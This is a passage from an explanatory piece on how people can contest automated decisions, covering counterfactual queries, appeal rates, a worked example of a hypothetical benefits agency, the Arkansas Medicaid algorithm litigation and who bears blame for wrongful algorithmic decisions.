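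Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful. If a company's model would have offered someone an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, they think she has grounds to demand that the company revoke its decision. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Huang and Grote ask for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. They also make different assumptions about the institution. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it gains from correcting mistakes. Huang and Grote expect the institution to resist, since it could lose trust or money by admitting a mistake, and they worry that it will choose whichever true explanation is least useful to the person.

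Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model their own questions. One question per characteristic may not be enough. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of three such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 2³ − 1 = 7 questions, and testing ten takes 1,023. Unlimited questions could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote suggest limiting the number of questions and having a trained case worker help choose them.

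Stewart proposes something similar, with a limit of about 50 questions. In his example, a 58-year-old applicant gets a hiring score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives ask the questions, because a fraudster could use the answers to learn how to avoid being flagged. The invented benefits agency would fall under this exception.

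Someone contesting a decision may find a copy of her file more useful than an explanation from the model. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its record of her debts is wrong. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned debt. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be cheaper and much more reliable.

#### Evidence and success in court

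Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for those without access. In four of the failed cases, the organisation had explained the decision in detail.

The gap between 93% and 9% is very weak evidence of what access would do for an average claimant. Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and strong cases are more likely to get access, as Stewart acknowledges. His definition makes the problem worse, since he counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a strong case usually can. He also coded every case himself, and two of his tables give different numbers of failures. A better argument for letting the claimant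 see her evidence is that she can't correct a bank balance she has never seen.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision should include access to one's data, some ability to query the model, and information about whether equally good models disagree. They present this as an interpretation of existing law, so Europeans may already have some of these rights, though a bank would probably dispute most of them.

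### How many people get a remedy

Suppose the hypothetical agency stops payments to all 2,850 honest people its model flags in a year. If one in five of them appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed, 570 people appeal and 456 get their money back, which leaves 2,394 without it.

If caseworkers first catch 60% of the wrongful stops, only 1,140 honest people lose their payments. At the same rates of appeal and success, 182 of them get their money back and 958 don't.

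The agency could also learn from the appeals it loses. If its staff notice that one fault, such as counting a relative's savings, caused 70% of the errors, the agency could reopen every case with that fault, whether or not the person appealed.

| Honest people | No review before the stop | Review catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lose their payments | 2,850 | 1,140 |
| Appeal | 570 | 228 |
| Win their appeals | 456 | 182 |
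| Still wronged after appeals | 2,394 | 958 |
| Still wronged after the agency reopens similar cases | 718 | 287 |

Reopening similar cases leaves fewer people without a remedy than review does (718 against 958), but the remedy comes much later. Suppose a successful appeal takes four months and the agency takes ten months to find the fault and reopen the other cases. The people who eventually get their money back would wait a total of about 18,600 months without review, compared with about 7,400 months with review.

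Increasing the number of appeals would help more people than making appeals fairer. If one in five honest people appealed and all of them won, 2,280 would remain without a remedy, compared with 1,938 if two in five appealed and 80% of them won. An agency might therefore do more good with a clearer letter and a simple form than with better-trained appeal officers.

The table assumes that the fault causes 70% of the errors both before and after review. If caseworkers are especially good at spotting the fault, reopening cases helps fewer people. For example, if they catch 80% of the errors it causes and only 13% of the others, the overall catch rate is still 60%, but 622 people end up without a remedy instead of 287. If they catch 80% of the other errors and only 51% of those caused by the fault, 144 people end up without one. The calculation also assumes that the agency finds every case with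 the fault and corrects it properly, and that people affected by the fault appeal and win as often as anyone else.

Review also costs money. If caseworkers overturn 10% of the correct recommendations, they release 400 fraudulent claims a year. At the costs given earlier, these frauds cost 160,000 units and reading 6,850 files costs another 411,000. The 1,710 wrongful stops that review prevents would have cost 1,710,000. Reopening cases also costs money, because some fraudsters will have the same fault in their files, and the agency must pay them or find better evidence.

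Caseworkers' reviews might also reveal the fault much sooner. Caseworkers who catch 60% of the errors will overturn about 1,200 stops caused by the fault, compared with about 130 overturned on appeal. If the caseworkers record why they overturned each stop, a supervisor could spot the pattern within weeks, without waiting for the appeals.

### Appeal rates in practice

The example's appeal rate is higher than the rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare Advantage insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will cover it. They denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly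 overturned 80.7% of those, so about 9% of all denials were reversed at least in part. At these rates, about 2,590 of the invented agency's 2,850 victims would get no remedy from appeals.

The comparison is inexact. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those requests from the rest. Also, the 80% in the example is the success rate of people the agency had wronged, while KFF's figure covers everyone who appealed.

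A high reversal rate doesn't prove that the original decisions were bad. As KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a document. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the other 3.6 million denials were wrong. Reversal rates also vary widely between insurers. At Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of the appeals, while at Centene they won 95.5%.

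In the traditional, government-run part of Medicare, which requires approval for far fewer services than Medicare's private plans do, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. Appeals could be rare for a service yet often succeed. For certain medical equipment, patients and providers appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals.

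#### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise these decisions. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaint rules.

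A platform may therefore remove a post with no person involved, but it can't reject the user's complaint that way. This concentrates human review on complaints, which are fewer than removals. If a platform removes a million posts and users complain about 3% of the removals, its staff have 30,000 cases to review. However, users who don't complain get no human review.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the staff must do. A moderator who reads and decides each complaint clearly satisfies the rule. A supervisor who watches a program answer thousands of complaints, and intervenes occasionally, might argue that she is supervising too. In Baum and Laux's terms, she would be on the loop, and a user whose complaint she never opened would have received two automatic decisions in a row.

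A user who loses can go to court or take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Users can also seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaking the Act's rules. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These numbers need the same caution as Medicare's, because a platform that restores any post whose owner complains will report a very high reversal rate, however accurate its removals were.

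### The Arkansas Medicaid cases

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgment to decide how many hours of care each person needed until 2016, when the state let an algorithm set the hours. Under the earlier system, a nurse's assessment had given Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving, 56 hours a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

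*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. Some had to lie in their own waste or got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them. Ledgerwood and six others sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

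In May 2018 a judge banned the algorithm, but only because the state's Department of Human Services had not given adequate public notice before adopting it. The department got an emergency rule approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The rule used the same method. The judge held the department in contempt, but the supreme court disagreed with him in April 2019 and found the emergency rule lawful, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Because the plaintiffs had won on a point of procedure, the department could fix the problem without correcting anyone's hours.

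Some corrections came through publicity and politics rather than the courts. According to the plaintiffs' side, media coverage forced the state to fix errors in the algorithm, and the legislature told the state to stop using the system. A federal trial also got people better information about their cuts so they could challenge them.

The state introduced a different system in 2019 that still used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that the new system classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care. According to *Elder v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), Medicaid rules require the state to send notice at least 10 days before cutting care and forbid the cut while a timely appeal is pending. Three people appealed immediately and asked to keep their care in the meantime. The department cut it anyway, and for several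 months they skipped meals, fell and missed medical treatment.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that the organisation told the department about this problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019. On paper, people had the right to appeal and to keep their care during the appeal, but no one inside the department would act on the warnings.

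The three eventually sued the officials personally, because states are largely immune from claims for money in federal court. They settled for $460,000, including legal costs. The department also had to change its notices and appeal procedures for all of the roughly 11,000 people in the programme, train its staff and meet Legal Aid every quarter. The remedy therefore covered similar cases too, but it came about four years after the cuts, and only the three plaintiffs received compensation.

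Other claimants may not get that far. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that had let the Arkansas case go ahead, threw out a lawsuit by a Nebraska woman who said the state had ended her Medicaid without proper notice, ruling that the state was immune. In May 2026 another Nebraskan, backed by four non-profit groups, sued over the state's new system for assessing home care, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026).

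### How institutions answer challenges

Arkansas is one of 43 cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which identifies six ways institutions respond when people challenge their AI systems.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some people's care hours had gone up |
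| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its own appeals process before going to court |
| Defend the algorithm | Arkansas called its system "much more objective" than human judgment |
| Keep the details secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit |

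Some of these responses can be legitimate. Some people's hours in Arkansas did go up, and a formula can be more consistent than a nurse. But the institution may still be wrong about a particular person, so a challenger does better to return to her own case and to whether the institution followed its own rules. In Idaho, disabled people who couldn't examine the formula argued instead that the state had given them no real opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026, some 14 years after the dispute began.

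Challenges succeeded much faster when the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. The UK government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' exam grades in 2020 and used their teachers' grades instead within the same year. Pi and colleagues group the results of challenges into relief for individuals, changes to the system, wider reforms, and little or no change. One kind of result doesn't reliably lead to another. Arkansas gave some people back pay but resisted changing its algorithm, and the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended.

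We can't tell from the 43 cases how common each response is, because Pi and colleagues selected them from news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents. An agency that quietly corrected its mistake after one phone call would be unlikely to appear. The list is most useful as a warning about what to prepare for. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat enforcing a victory as a separate stage. The invented agency could make enforcement easier by publishing, for each fault it finds, how many people were affected and how many have been refunded.

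### Who takes the blame

When an institution does admit that something went wrong, it may blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a front-line worker with little control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects its designers and the organisation that uses it. For example, the law held the operator of the Uber test car responsible, but not the company.

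Pi and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases. After a wrong facial-recognition match led Detroit police to falsely accuse a pregnant woman, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology. He may have had a point, since officers can check a match before acting on it. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming a person is sometimes valid. But staff can check a tool's output only if they have the time and information. In Arkansas, Bob Taylor, one of the three plaintiffs in the later case, said that his cuts were not necessarily the nurses' fault and blamed "the people who made that policy".

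Chiodo and colleagues argue that explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it involve an unavoidable trade-off. When a caseworker only approves or rejects a program's recommendation, what she did is easy to identify. A long exchange between her and the program reveals more about the decision but makes it harder to tell which step went wrong.

The tension is real, but calling it "unavoidable" seems too strong. With a complete log, an engineer can rerun the claim with one answer changed. If correcting the caseworker's entry from £14,000 to £2,000 changes the recommendation, then the recommendation depended on her entry. Chiodo and colleagues reply, in effect, that the influence of each answer may remain unknown even with a record, which is true in some cases. A different answer might lead to a new question that nobody ever answered, or two mistakes might each have been enough to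 cause the stop.

In the simple set-up, a signature shows who approved a decision, but that person may not be responsible for it. If the program's summary left out the claimant's letter and the caseworker had four minutes for the file, her signature is evidence against the wrong person. The set-up may just make it easier to find a scapegoat, which Chiodo and colleagues themselves want to prevent.

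The claimant also does not need to know which step caused the mistake before she gets her money back. The agency made the decision and can pay her first, then argue with its software supplier. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about fares, the airline tried to avoid this kind of responsibility by claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but the customer still got compensation.

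When nobody can identify what caused a wrongful decision, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos lawsuits. Some workers had breathed fibres at several workplaces and later developed a deadly cancer, but couldn't prove which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar rule could divide the cost of a wrongful decision between the agency, its supplier and perhaps others.

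The asbestos cases also show a weakness of this idea, because a worker lost the share of compensation owed by any employer that had gone bankrupt. Later the same year, Parliament changed the rule for this cancer so that a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible employer, who could then claim from the others. That rule would suit a benefits claimant better, because she has no way of knowing how the agency and its supplier divided the work. Influence over a decision is also harder to measure than exposure to asbestos. A caseworker who answered three of a program's ten questions might have 30% of the responsibility, almost none, or nearly all of it.

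The agency still has to decide how to treat the caseworker who missed the letter. It could give ten of her colleagues the same file, with the same summary and the same four minutes to review it. If eight of them also stop the payment, disciplining her won't protect the next claimant, and the agency should change the summary or allow more time. If nine of them find the letter, it is reasonable to ask how she handled the file.
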